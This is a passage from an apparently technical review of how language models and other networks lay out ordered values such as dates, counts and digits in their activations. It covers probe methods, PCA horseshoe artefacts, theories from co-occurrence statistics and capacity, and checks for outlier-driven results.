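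The task without a winner helps explain why scores can be so close. It asked which person did something in a warm or a cold month, so there were only two labels, and six of the seven shapes got exactly the same score. Any two points can be the ends of a line or of a semicircle. More generally, if the centroids span enough dimensions, a linear map can send them to almost any shape, and the fit will carry over to held-out inputs whose values also occur in training. This applies to the durations, for example, which come from a fixed list of a few dozen expressions. A low stress therefore means that the shape can be read out linearly, which may be true of several shapes at once. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may represent the same quantity with more than one geometry.

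### When distances along a curve mean something

SMDS asks whether a linear map can produce a given shape. Modell and colleagues ask instead whether distances along the curve that is already there match distances between the values. Their theory has two assumptions. The first is the continuous one-to-one match between values and directions. The second is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of the directions depends only on the distance d between the values and falls as that distance grows:

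cosine similarity = g(d²), with g′(0) < 0

From this they prove that any path along the curve is √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding path between the values. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 × (cosine similarity). For two values a very small distance d apart, this is approximately −2g′(0)d², so the step between them along the curve has length of about √(−2g′(0)) · d. A long path is a sum of such steps, so the same factor applies to all of it.

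On the half circle, values d apart have a cosine similarity of cos(πd/4), so the factor is π/4. The four steps from 1 to 5 therefore cover an arc length of π. The straight-line distance between 1 and 5 is only 2, and straight-line distance does not grow in proportion to the difference between the values.

Modell and colleagues derive two tests. The first is to plot cosine similarity against squared distance and check for a downward slope near zero. The second is to link each activation to its nearest neighbours, estimate path lengths from the shortest routes through the links, and compare them with the distances between the values.

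The years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small failed the second test when distance was the number of years between them, because recent years were too far apart in the activations. Modell and colleagues then measured distance between values of log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, and path lengths matched with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is about six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose this scale after the first one failed, so it needs checking on another model. Dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model passed with the ordinary circular distance, at a correlation of 0.97.

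These tests measure spacing and can't distinguish a line from an arc, because the theory scales every vector to length 1. This puts all the points on a sphere, and no three points on a sphere lie on a straight line. The tests are also fragile, because a single false link between two distant parts of the curve creates a shortcut that distorts many path lengths at once. Modell and colleagues say they often have to remove such links by hand.

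### Learning the shape from the activations

Researchers call it superposition when a network represents many things by adding their vectors together. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes the activation as

x = φ(z) + η

where φ(z) is the point on the curve for the value z, and η is everything else. The method, called the Manifold Probe, estimates φ without a list of candidate shapes.

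An ordinary probe predicts z. The Manifold Probe also learns which function of z to predict. It chooses a function f, weights w and a constant b to minimise

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

The last term penalises wiggly functions. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution. The probe then finds the next most predictable function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Finally, a regression of the activations on each function fₖ gives the direction uₖ that encodes it, and the curve is

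φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Given enough values, this method finds one predictable function for a straight line and two for a half circle, the horizontal position and the height. It can therefore detect the bend, which a probe for the value alone cannot.

Modell applied it to 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. The most predictable function was very close to the year itself, which is why an ordinary probe works. The activations also encoded other functions. After a rotation to make them easier to interpret, the first five roughly picked out individual decades, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.44 on held-out works. The timeline therefore bends through several dimensions, though most of the variance in each decade function remains unexplained. In a steering test, adding points from the fitted curve to the activations shifted the model's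 answers for release years towards the target.

The method assumes that the variable is independent of everything else in the input. If most of the recent works in a dataset were songs and most of the older ones were books, the fitted curve would partly follow the direction from books to songs. The method also needs many examples, perhaps tens of thousands for the largest models.

### Turning angles

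We can also measure bending without fitting anything. Take the steps between successive centroids, vₜ = cₜ₊₁ − cₜ, and compute the angle between each step and the next:

θₜ = arccos( vₜ·vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖) )

Every turning angle is 0 on a straight line and 45 degrees on the half circle. The measure comes from a 2019 study by Hénaff and colleagues of how people perceive video, where the successive points are frames. Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) apply it to artificial vision models in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*. They point out that it differs from cosine similarity, which compares the points themselves. The turning angle compares differences between points, so it doesn't depend on the origin, but it does depend on the spacing of the values. Using only the values 1, 3 and 5 on the half circle would double the angle to 90 degrees.

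Noise makes everything look more bent. Successive steps share a point, and an error that lengthens one step in some direction shortens the next. If s is the true length of each step, θ the true angle, and ν the expected squared error of each centroid summed over all dimensions, then in a high-dimensional space the measured angle has a cosine of about

(s² cos θ − ν) / (s² + 2ν)

With no signal, the cosine is −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees. Harrington and colleagues saw the effect of noise in a vision model with a layer that deliberately adds noise. The angles fell until that layer and then rose sharply. Switching the noise off made the rise smaller but did not remove it, so noise was only part of the cause.

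One remedy is to split the inputs into two halves, compute each centroid separately in each half, and take every dot product between a centroid from one half and a centroid from the other. The errors in the two centroids are then independent, so their products average to zero.

### Counting dimensions

The participation ratio turns the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the principal components into an effective number of dimensions:

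PR = (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ²

The participation ratio is 1 for a line, 2 for a perfect circle and 1.52 for our half circle. It doesn't need an arbitrary variance threshold, but it ignores the order of the values, and a single outlying centroid can move it towards 1. Noise spreads variance over extra directions, which raises the ratio, up to a maximum of n − 1 for n centroids.

To compare the two measures, suppose each of 1,000 dimensions has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Neighbours on the line below are as far apart as neighbours on the half circle.

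| | Line, no noise | Line with noise | Half circle, no noise | Half circle with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning angle | 0° | 52° | 45° | 66° |
| Participation ratio | 1 | 1.10 | 1.52 | 1.71 |

The noisy line has a larger turning angle than the clean half circle. Noise affects the participation ratio much less here because the ratio depends on the overall spread of the points, which is large compared with the noise, while the angle depends on individual steps.

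The participation ratio estimates extrinsic dimension. Estimators of intrinsic dimension use small neighbourhoods, where a curve is nearly straight. One common method takes the distances r₁ and r₂ from each of N points to its two nearest neighbours and computes N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁). On a randomly sampled curve, the estimate is near 1. Noise raises it, because at distances smaller than the noise the points spread in every direction. In spaces of many dimensions, the estimate tends to be too low, because there are never enough samples to fill a neighbourhood.

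Such estimators work poorly on centroids. If 100 centroids lie evenly spaced on a perfect line, r₁ and r₂ are equal for all but the two end points, and the formula returns 72 dimensions. Applying it to individual activations avoids the even spacing, but an activation's nearest neighbours may then share its value, in which case the estimate describes the scatter among activations with the same value rather than the curve connecting different values.

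### Straight in which metric?

All of these angles and distances are Euclidean, so they depend on how each direction is scaled. If we shrink the height of the half circle to a tenth and keep its width the same, the participation ratio falls from 1.52 to 1.01, and the path from 1 to 5 is then only 1% longer than the straight-line distance. If we stretch the height tenfold instead, PC1 becomes the vertical direction, along which 1 and 5 have the same position. Neither change adds or removes information, and a later layer could undo either one by adjusting its weights.

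This is a practical concern because Lee and Kondor showed that models with identical outputs can differ by an invertible affine map. Such a map keeps straight lines straight and evenly spaced points evenly spaced, but it can turn a circle into an ellipse, and it changes turning angles, cosine similarities and participation ratios. An ordinary linear probe has the same R² before and after the map, and SMDS has the same stress apart from the effect of its ridge penalty. SMDS therefore can't distinguish a circle from an ellipse.

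The same issue arises in Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026). *How to Track Your Tangent Space* separates the straight and curved parts of an activation by projecting it onto the tangent space, the flat space that touches the manifold at that point. A point on a ray from the origin lies within its own tangent space, whereas a point on a circle centred on the origin is perpendicular to its tangent space. The split therefore depends on where the origin is and how "perpendicular" is defined. Mackey and colleagues argue that the usual choices are not arbitrary, because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, which gives the zero vector a special role, and many models rescale each activation by its Euclidean size before passing it to a layer.

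This argument is reasonable for the origin, but I find it weaker for the metric, because the same rescaling step usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Two alternatives to Euclidean distance are the Mahalanobis distance, which divides each direction by how much activations normally vary along it, and the Fisher metric, which measures how much a small movement changes the model's output probabilities. Mackey and colleagues have made a preliminary comparison of all three. A claim that a layout is curved is safer if it also holds under a different metric.

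### From probes to fitted shapes in arithmetic

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these steps in one pipeline. It studies two-digit addition and multiplication in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, using the activations at the final equals sign. It tests 108 quantities, such as the operands, their digits, the carries and the digits of the answer. Each combination of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing method is one cell.

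The first stage finds a subspace by computing the principal directions of the centroids, weighted by how often each value occurs. To allow for noise, it then shuffles the labels 1,000 times and keeps only the directions whose strength exceeds the 99th percentile of the shuffled results. The median number of directions kept was nine and the maximum was 199. Without preprocessing, 89% of cells had at least one such direction. Because the labels are shuffled between individual problems, this test shows only that the centroids differ, not that they are in order.

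The second stage compares shapes inside that subspace. Each shape k assigns features φₖ(v) to the value v. For a circle, these are cos ωv and sin ωv. The model for an activation's coordinates is

z = Wᵀφₖ(v) + noise

where W places the shape in the subspace. Instead of choosing the best W, Kumar and colleagues average the probability of the data over all possible W, weighted by a prior. The result is called the evidence for the shape. A flexible shape spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so it wins only if the data need the flexibility. The candidates include a line, a circle, a helix, a torus (two circles with different periods) and a "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes with the value. A shape must beat a plain cubic curve by 5 units of log evidence, which makes the data about 150 times as probable under that shape.

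| Shape with the highest evidence | Cells |
|---|---|
| Ribbon | 1,208 |
| Torus | 230 |
| Cubic curve | 13 |
| Circle | 4 |
| Helix | 2 |

The line never came first. Among the core quantities, the typical margin over the cubic curve in the clearest cases was over 10,000 units of log evidence. SMDS produced near-ties instead, and I think the difference comes as much from the methods as from the models. Log evidence adds up over thousands of problems, so even a slight but systematic departure from a circle becomes decisive. The ribbon also includes the line, the circle and the helix as special cases, so its higher score shows that those simpler shapes are not exactly right, but not how far off they are. Kumar and colleagues limit their conclusions to the candidate shapes, noise model and prior they used.

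The third stage tests whether the shape belongs to the quantity itself. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so an apparent shape for the last digit could be the shape for that product. Kumar and colleagues remove the subspaces of related quantities and fit the shapes again. They call a shape "owned" if its lead over the cubic curve grows, and "inherited" otherwise. Of 1,330 cells, 81% were inherited, including every one for the last digit of a product. Whether a shape counts as inherited depends on the list of related quantities, which Kumar and colleagues drew up before the experiments.

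The last stage ablates the directions that the shape occupies. Ablating them lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.6 for ablating the whole subspace from the first stage. Owned shapes affected the output about as often as inherited ones. Only 46 of the 1,330 cells passed all four stages.

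## Why do ordered values so often form curves?

Straight lines rank poorly when researchers compare them with other shapes. In Kumar and colleagues' study of arithmetic, a line did not rank first in any of 1,457 cells. Part of the explanation is statistical and isn't specific to neural networks. Statisticians have known for more than fifty years that ordered data tend to form an arch in a plot of the first two principal components, even when the data contain little besides the order.

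### Legislators on a horseshoe

Archaeologists saw the arch when they tried to put finds in date order, and ecologists saw it when they compared species along a gradient such as altitude. Psychologists call it the Guttman effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, worked out the mathematics for voting in the 2005 US House of Representatives. They took the 401 members who voted on at least 90% of the roll calls and defined the distance between two members as roughly the share of 669 votes on which they disagreed. Multidimensional scaling placed the members of each party on a separate horseshoe-shaped curve.

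Their model starts with legislators at evenly spaced positions from left to right. Each bill divides them at some cut-point, and everyone on one side votes against everyone on the other. Two legislators then disagree on exactly those bills whose cut-points fall between them, so the share of disagreements is proportional to the distance d between their positions. Large distances are often less reliable than small ones, so Diaconis and colleagues compress them by using 1 − e^(−d) instead. For positions x from 0 to 1, the first two coordinates are then approximately proportional to

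sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)),

apart from a constant. The first coordinate grows over most of the range. The second is highest in the middle and lowest at both ends, so the two together trace a horseshoe.

The result bends even though the positions in this model form a straight line, because the input to the scaling is votes, not positions. Each bill is a separate coordinate of a legislator's voting record. Moving one place to the right flips the votes on the bills whose cut-points lie between the two positions, and no bill flips twice, so every step goes in a new direction, perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Diaconis and colleagues note that uncompressed distances give much the same waves, so the compression isn't essential either.

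### Four perpendicular steps

The smallest useful case has five points joined by four mutually perpendicular steps of length 1, so no direction is preferred.

| Value | Position | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −0.97 | −0.44 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −0.60 | 0.17 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.54 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 5 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.97 | −0.44 |

We find the principal components by subtracting the mean from the points and taking the dot product of every pair. The eigenvalues of the resulting similarity matrix, about 2.62, 0.72, 0.38 and 0.28, are the variances along the four components. PC1 holds 65% of the variance and has a correlation of 0.996 with the order of the values, while PC2 is an arch.

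Neighbouring values differ in one coordinate, but 1 and 5 differ in all four. PC1 combines the four steps because that direction spreads the points out more than any single axis does. The plot of PC1 against PC2 captures 84% of the variance and shows a smooth arch, although the actual path turns through a right angle at every point.

Linear probes do well on this path too. When each value is held out in turn, the smallest-weight probe that fits the other four exactly also predicts 2, 3 and 4 exactly, and misses 1 and 5 by one each. The R² on held-out values is 0.80, slightly higher than the 0.74 for the half circle.

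For n points, the variance along the kth component is

λₖ = 1 / (2(1 − cos(πk/n)))

and the component itself is a cosine wave with k half-cycles. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived this formula for long random walks. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, random steps are almost perpendicular to one another, so a random walk behaves like the path above. As the walk gets longer, the share of variance on the kth component approaches 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

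The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* shows how misleading this can be. A random walk in 5 dimensions still looks random when plotted on its first two principal components. In 500 dimensions, the walk appears to move steadily from left to right along a smooth arch. So an arch can arise just because each point in a sequence equals the previous one plus something new.

### Why the components are waves

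The waves come from a symmetry. Suppose that the similarity between values i and j is C(|i − j|), so that it depends only on how far apart they are, and that the values form a closed loop. Take a wave, cos(ωj), that fits around the loop a whole number of times, and multiply it by the similarity matrix. The two values at distance d from j contribute

C(d) cos(ω(j + d)) + C(d) cos(ω(j − d)) = 2C(d) cos(ωd) · cos(ωj)

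to the jth entry of the result. This is the original wave times a number that doesn't depend on j. Adding up the contributions from all distances gives the same wave again, multiplied by

λ(ω) = C(0) + 2 Σ C(d) cos(ωd).

An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only rescales, so the principal components are waves for any function C. C determines only how much variance each wave explains. When similarity falls off gradually with distance, slow waves explain the most variance, because values close enough to be similar lie on the same part of a slow wave and reinforce each other.

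On a loop, each frequency has a sine and a cosine with equal variance, and the slowest pair forms a circle. On an open sequence, the end values have neighbours on only one side, which changes the shape of the waves. The slowest wave has about half a cycle and rises from one end to the other. The next has about one full cycle, which produces the arch.

Neuroscientists have repeatedly mistaken such waves for oscillations in the brain. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Maxwell Shinn traced them to two ordinary properties of recordings: signals are smooth, and the same signal may arrive at slightly different times. In a commentary on Shinn's paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording stress that many different datasets can have similar principal components, so the components alone are weak evidence of what produced them.

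The effect of time shifts is easy to derive. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), each with its own strength aᵢ and small delay or advance τᵢ. For small shifts, the response of neuron i is approximately

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t).

The derivative z′ of a bell-shaped curve z is positive and then negative. PCA returns it as a second component, even though the neurons carry only one signal.

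### From word counts to circles and timelines

In language models, the symmetry could come from the training text. Karkada and colleagues developed this idea for word embedding models such as word2vec, which produce static word vectors. An earlier result shows that the components of these vectors are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together and Pᵢ is the overall probability of word i. The entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance.

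The central assumption is that, for words on a common scale, Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between them. January and March, for example, should be as strongly associated as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because sliding both words along the scale makes no difference. In Wikipedia, they found that months and historical years follow it well, with an association that falls off roughly exponentially:

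C(Δ) = e^(−Δ/σ)

Here Δ is the distance on a scale from −1 to 1, and σ sets how quickly the association fades.

For a closed sequence, the embeddings then consist of sine and cosine pairs that complete n = 1, 2, 3, … cycles. For an open sequence, the waves alternate between sines and cosines, and their frequencies are not whole multiples of one another. In both cases, with many values, the amplitude of the nth wave is proportional to

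aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²))

where kₙ is the wave's frequency, equal to πn for a closed sequence. With σ = 2, the first two waves of the open sequence are exactly those of the legislators' horseshoe, after allowing for the different scale.

The amplitudes shrink as the frequency rises, so the top two components show a plain circle or arch and the later ones add ripples. The formula also implies that the circle never lies in a single plane, because the second pair of waves has at least a quarter of the variance of the first, however large σ is. Modell and colleagues observed this in the open-weight model Mistral 7B, where the circles of months and weekdays rise and fall along a third component that earlier two-dimensional plots did not show.

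### Why linear probes then succeed

A linear probe on these embeddings approximates a straight line with a weighted sum of waves. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on its error for closed sequences and their higher-dimensional equivalents. If the probe uses the top r components, the error as a share of the coordinate's variance shrinks at least as fast as 1/r for a sequence and 1/√r for a two-dimensional map. They construct a probe that computes the Fourier series of f(x) = x using only the available frequencies, so the error is what the missing frequencies would have contributed.

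For a closed sequence with many values, the nth frequency accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the coordinate's variance. One pair of waves gives an R² of only 0.61, close to the 0.66 for seven weekdays on a circle, while five pairs give 0.89. The probe needs several pairs for a close fit because the coordinate jumps from its highest value to its lowest where the loop closes.

Open sequences have no such jump. On a long path of perpendicular steps, the first wave alone gives an R² of 96/π⁴, or about 0.986.

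### Months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, with text embedding models and with the internal activations of large language models. The months formed a loop in all of them, and the years formed an open curve with ripples. In the word embeddings, plotting the years on any two components produced the looping figures expected from two waves of different frequencies. US states are unevenly spaced, so the formulas don't apply directly. Karkada and colleagues instead assumed that the association between two of the 48 contiguous states depends only on the distance between their centres, and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, as do those of the real models.

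The agreement looks good, but most of the comparisons are side-by-side plots, and σ is a free parameter. Karkada and colleagues also derive the theory only for word embeddings, which doesn't prove that a transformer has this geometry for the same reason. They point out that a transformer also adapts to context. When the context makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

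Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on the associations between months, which seemed to create it. They deleted all of these associations from the 25,000-word Wikipedia matrix and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from what was left. Surprisingly, the months (without the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order, and their similarities even came close to the deleted associations.

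The explanation lies in the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse holds for "beach". In a simplified model, each seasonal word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g peaks at 0. Averaging over the year makes the association between any two seasonal words depend only on the gap between their favourite times. The symmetry then follows from the model and no longer needs to be an assumption.

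With N seasonal words, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N, so deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly changes them if N is large. In the experiments, adding a handful of highly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the months' order, but adding the number words "one" to "seventeen" was not. The recovery depends on compression, because embeddings with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the deletions exactly.

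### Squeezing many values into few dimensions

Text statistics can't fully explain the curves, because some quantities have no words for their values. To break lines at the right place, a model must track how many characters the current line contains, yet no token stands for "42 characters so far". *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* offers a different explanation, based on how many values a network must tell apart.

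Suppose the network must distinguish 150 counts, and neighbouring counts must be at least δ apart to stand out from the noise. On a straight line, the first and last counts would be at least 149δ apart, so some activations would be far longer than others. Rescaling activations before each layer makes the counts harder to distinguish, because a straight line seen from the origin covers at most 180 degrees, which leaves about 1.2 degrees between neighbours on average. Giving every count its own dimension would keep them apart but take up 150 dimensions.

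A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. The circle (cos t, sin t) and the curve

(cos t, sin t, cos 5t, sin 5t) / √2

both stay at distance 1 from the origin, but the second is 3.6 times as long. The same number of values can therefore be 3.6 times as far from their neighbours. In return, values further apart may become harder to distinguish. The cosine similarity of two points at an angle Δ along this curve is (cos Δ + cos 5Δ)/2, which reaches 0 at 30 degrees but is back up to 0.65 at 72 degrees.

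*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* demonstrates the effect with a toy example of 150 unit vectors in 150 dimensions, arranged in a circle so that each vector is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. It then projects them onto the top five eigenvectors of their similarity matrix, which gives the best five-dimensional least-squares approximation to the original similarities.

By the symmetry argument, these five eigenvectors are a constant and the two slowest pairs of waves. If only close neighbours are similar to begin with, the five eigenvalues are nearly equal, and the cosine similarity after the projection is approximately

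(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

for two points at an angle Δ around the original circle.

| Angle between two values | Similarity after projection |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 |
| 72° | 0 |
| 104° | −0.25 |
| 144° | 0 |
| 180° | 0.2 |

The original similarity drops to 0 and stays there, but after the projection it falls below 0 and rises again, a pattern known as ringing. This happens because sharp peaks require fast waves, which the projection removes. In a plot of the first three components, the circle has ripples.

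A second demonstration, which doesn't use eigenvectors, simulates 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side in the sequence and repels all the others. The points settle into a rippled loop with two rings of raised similarity. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions makes the loop more curved. In three dimensions, the loop resembles the seam of a baseball, much like the curves that Modell and colleagues found for colours, dates and years.

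Both demonstrations assume that neighbouring values should be similar and distant ones should not. Under that assumption, ripples result from having too few dimensions, but whether training imposes these requirements is a separate question. The two constructions also differ in a way that matters for computation. On a curve made of sine and cosine pairs, a single rotation moves every value forward by the same amount. The attracting and repelling points generally settle on a curve without this property. The curve that *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* measures for character counts has it, which favours the wave construction.

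Modell and colleagues suggest that curves may also occupy extra dimensions because this lets a later layer compute more functions of the value with a single linear operation. An arc is enough if the layer uses only the value z. If it also uses z², z³ and so on up to zᵖ, the curve can provide them by weaving through p + 2 dimensions. This account doesn't require dimensions to be scarce. It predicts that a curve will bend more when the model uses the quantity in more ways, but Modell and colleagues offer it as a working hypothesis and don't test it.

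### When a straight line is cheapest

The strongest case for straight lines comes from networks that only have to put things in order. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) trains a network only on which of two adjacent items in a hidden order comes first, then tests it on items further apart. People and animals can do this too, and they find distant pairs easier than close ones, as if they were reading positions off a mental number line.

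Singh assumes that the network compares items along a fixed direction w of length 1. The score of item i is sᵢ = w·hᵢ, where hᵢ is its vector, and each item must beat the previous one by a margin γ:

sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ

Weight decay penalises large weights during training. Singh models it as a preference for the vectors with the smallest total squared length, Σ‖hᵢ‖². The part of each vector perpendicular to w adds length without affecting any score, so the best solution sets it to zero and all the vectors lie on one line. Any gap larger than γ would also add unnecessary length, so the items are evenly spaced and centred on the origin.

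Five items on a line have scores of −2γ, −γ, 0, γ and 2γ, with a total squared length of 10γ². Perpendicular steps can satisfy the same constraints, but each step must be 2γ long to advance by γ along w, so the total is 16γ². If order is all the network needs, the arch therefore encodes it with a larger total squared length than the line. A similar minimum-norm ray appears in the running-maximum network of Hindupur, Fel and Ba.

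### What the small transformers learned

Singh trained one-layer transformers on adjacent pairs from sequences of 10, 15 and 20 items. The models learned the training pairs almost immediately, but accuracy on distant pairs improved only later, as the share of variance on the first principal component (PC1) rose. For 15 items, the correlation between PC1 and the true order reached 0.96 at the best checkpoint. The models also gave more confident predictions for pairs of items further apart. Without weight decay, the embeddings never became orderly.

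The role of weight decay fits the theory, but the rest of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The path of perpendicular steps isn't a line, yet it has a correlation of 0.996 with the order along PC1, so a correlation of 0.96 can't establish that the embeddings lie on a line. The orderly layout also faded with further training, as accuracy on distant pairs and the share of variance on PC1 both declined. Singh reports the results from the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on those pairs. If weight decay favoured the line, we would expect longer training to preserve it, although Singh notes that the proof describes only the optimum and not how training proceeds.

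The spacing doesn't match either, because the items at the two ends were further out than even spacing would put them. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour each, and so one constraint instead of two. But the proof already includes those constraints and still produces equal gaps, so there must be another explanation. The stretching also doesn't fit a simple arch, in which PC1 squeezes the end values together.

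The proof also leaves out normalisation, which Singh's transformers apply before each computation. Rescaling all vectors to the same length would merge all items on the same side of the origin into one point, erasing their order. The transformer could avoid this by adding a constant vector, such as the learned vector for the token's position, which would move the line away from the origin. Rescaling would then turn the line into an arc.

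Singh also examined Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight language model, using digits, months and adjectives of size from "tiny" to "gigantic". Digit order had a correlation of 0.81 with PC2, while PC1 mostly separated 0 from the other digits. For the months, the correlation was 0.41. Twelve months in random order would reach 0.41 almost half the time if one could choose the best of the top three components. The correlation for digits is clearly better than chance, but a probe for them had a negative R² on held-out digits in some middle layers.

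Singh reasonably interprets the weak result for months as a sign that a cycle doesn't fit on a line, but the wave account also predicts a weak result. Linear probes for the three sets pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, so the model doesn't seem to have a general direction for "more".

### Where the accounts conflict

| Account | What determines the shape | Predicted layout |
|---|---|---|
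| Text statistics (Karkada and colleagues) | How often words occur together | Waves, with the slowest largest, and loops for cyclic variables |
| Capacity (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*) | How many values must be distinguishable in how many dimensions | More ripples for finer distinctions |
| Readable functions (Modell and colleagues) | What later layers compute from the value | More bending for quantities with more uses |
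| Minimum norm (Singh) | Weight decay, when only order matters | An evenly spaced straight line |

The first three accounts are largely compatible. The capacity argument and the text statistics both lead to waves through the same symmetry, so we can't tell from the waves alone which of the two is responsible. One test would be to keep the text the same and change how finely the model has to distinguish the values. The curve should keep its shape if text statistics alone determine it, but should have more ripples at higher precision if the capacity argument is right. In the line-breaking model, the number of characters remaining has a smaller range than the character count, and its curve takes up fewer dimensions, which is consistent with the capacity argument.

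The conflict with the minimum-norm account is sharper, because the two accounts predict different results from the same data. In Singh's training set, every item except the first and last appears only with its two neighbours. This is a form of translation symmetry, so by Karkada and colleagues' reasoning, a word embedding model trained on those pairs should learn waves. Singh's proof predicts a straight line with nothing on PC2. The PC1 results can't distinguish between these predictions, but plotting the later components against item order could.

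In a language model, the two pressures may well act on different parts of the same activation. Singh's constraints involve only comparisons, but a model that predicts text must also tell March from April. Adding that requirement to Singh's task would show whether the items still lie on a line when the network has to identify them as well as rank them.

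## How can a real layout be told from an artefact of the analysis?

An arch can appear in a plot of any ordered data whose neighbouring values are similar. A plot can also look orderly because of a single outlier, averaging, or something else that changes along with the variable. Bassi and Tomar's study of ordinal variables is useful for examining these errors because it applies the same measures to several variables and gets results ranging from apparently clean lines to no visible order.

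### Four tasks in three models

Bassi and Tomar asked whether other ordinal variables have curves like the one for character counts. They studied four tasks in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. One of the tasks, table position, has two variables, so the table below has five rows. Each range covers the three models, using the layer where the probe worked best in each.

| Variable | Values | Texts | Probe score on new data | Components for 90% of centroid variance |
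|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 3,000, half synthetic, half code | 53–57% accuracy | 1 |
| Table column | 0–8 | 2,000 synthetic tables | 98–100% accuracy | 1 |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 3,000 samples of Python | 94–95% accuracy | 2–3 |
| Table row | 0–14 | the same tables | 75–82% accuracy | 1–4 |
| Size of a number | 0–8 | 5,000 web texts | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

They also looked at the 20 sparse autoencoder features that differed most between values in the two Gemma models. For bracket depth in Gemma-2-2B, 15 of the 20 had a sharp peak at some depth and four rose or fell steadily. For numbers, 12 of the 20 had a sharp peak, but none rose or fell steadily.

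Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, each project the activation into a smaller space. Bassi and Tomar's "twist score" measures how much a head's projection rearranges the centroids. It is 1 minus the correlation between the distances before and after the projection. For bracket depth, the score never exceeded 0.13. In Qwen3-4B, it reached 0.80 for indentation and 0.72 for numbers. The heads with high scores kept the order of the indentation levels (rank correlations of at least 0.77) but lost the order of the numbers (at most 0.23).

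Bassi and Tomar tentatively conclude that a model automatically represents a value along a clean line when the value can be read from the token itself, as they think it can for brackets and table columns. They also suggest that values that depend on other tokens need more dimensions, and that number size, which depends on meaning, has no clean shape. The bracket results fit this explanation poorly. A closing bracket looks the same at every depth, and the probes scored at least 99% on their training data but only 53–57% on new data. Bassi and Tomar suspect that the probes relied on particular bracket characters.

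### One value far from the rest

At layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, the centroid for bracket depth 0 stands apart from the centroids for depths 2 to 10, which are nearly parallel to one another. Bassi and Tomar describe this as a one-dimensional manifold with one outlier, but the outlier alone could produce a first principal component that explains over 90% of the variance.

Suppose there are eleven centroids. Ten of them lie 0.5 units from their shared mean, in unrelated directions and equally far from one another. The eleventh lies 10 units from that mean, in yet another direction. The squared deviations from the overall mean then add up as follows:

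- between the outlier and the rest: (1 × 10 / 11) × 10² = 90.9
- among the ten: 10 × 0.5² = 2.5

PC1 points toward the outlier and holds 90.9 of the total variance of 93.4, or about 97%. The participation ratio is 1.06, close to the value of 1 for a perfect line. If the outlier is depth 0, PC1 also has a correlation of 0.5 with depth, although it only separates depth 0 from the other depths.

The remedy is to drop the outlier, recompute the principal components and test the order of the remaining values. In the example, PC1's share of the variance falls from 97% to 11%, because the ten remaining centroids are spread equally over nine dimensions. Repeating the analysis with each value left out in turn would catch outliers that nobody noticed in the plot.

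Depths 2 to 10 may still lie in order. Cosine similarity ignores length, so centroids with nearly the same direction could be spread out along a ray, and a large mean shared by all activations would push every cosine towards 1 whatever the layout. One autoencoder feature at layer 8 does rise steadily with depth. But the share of variance on PC1 can't show whether depths 2 to 10 are ordered while depth 0 is in the data.

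### Very long activations

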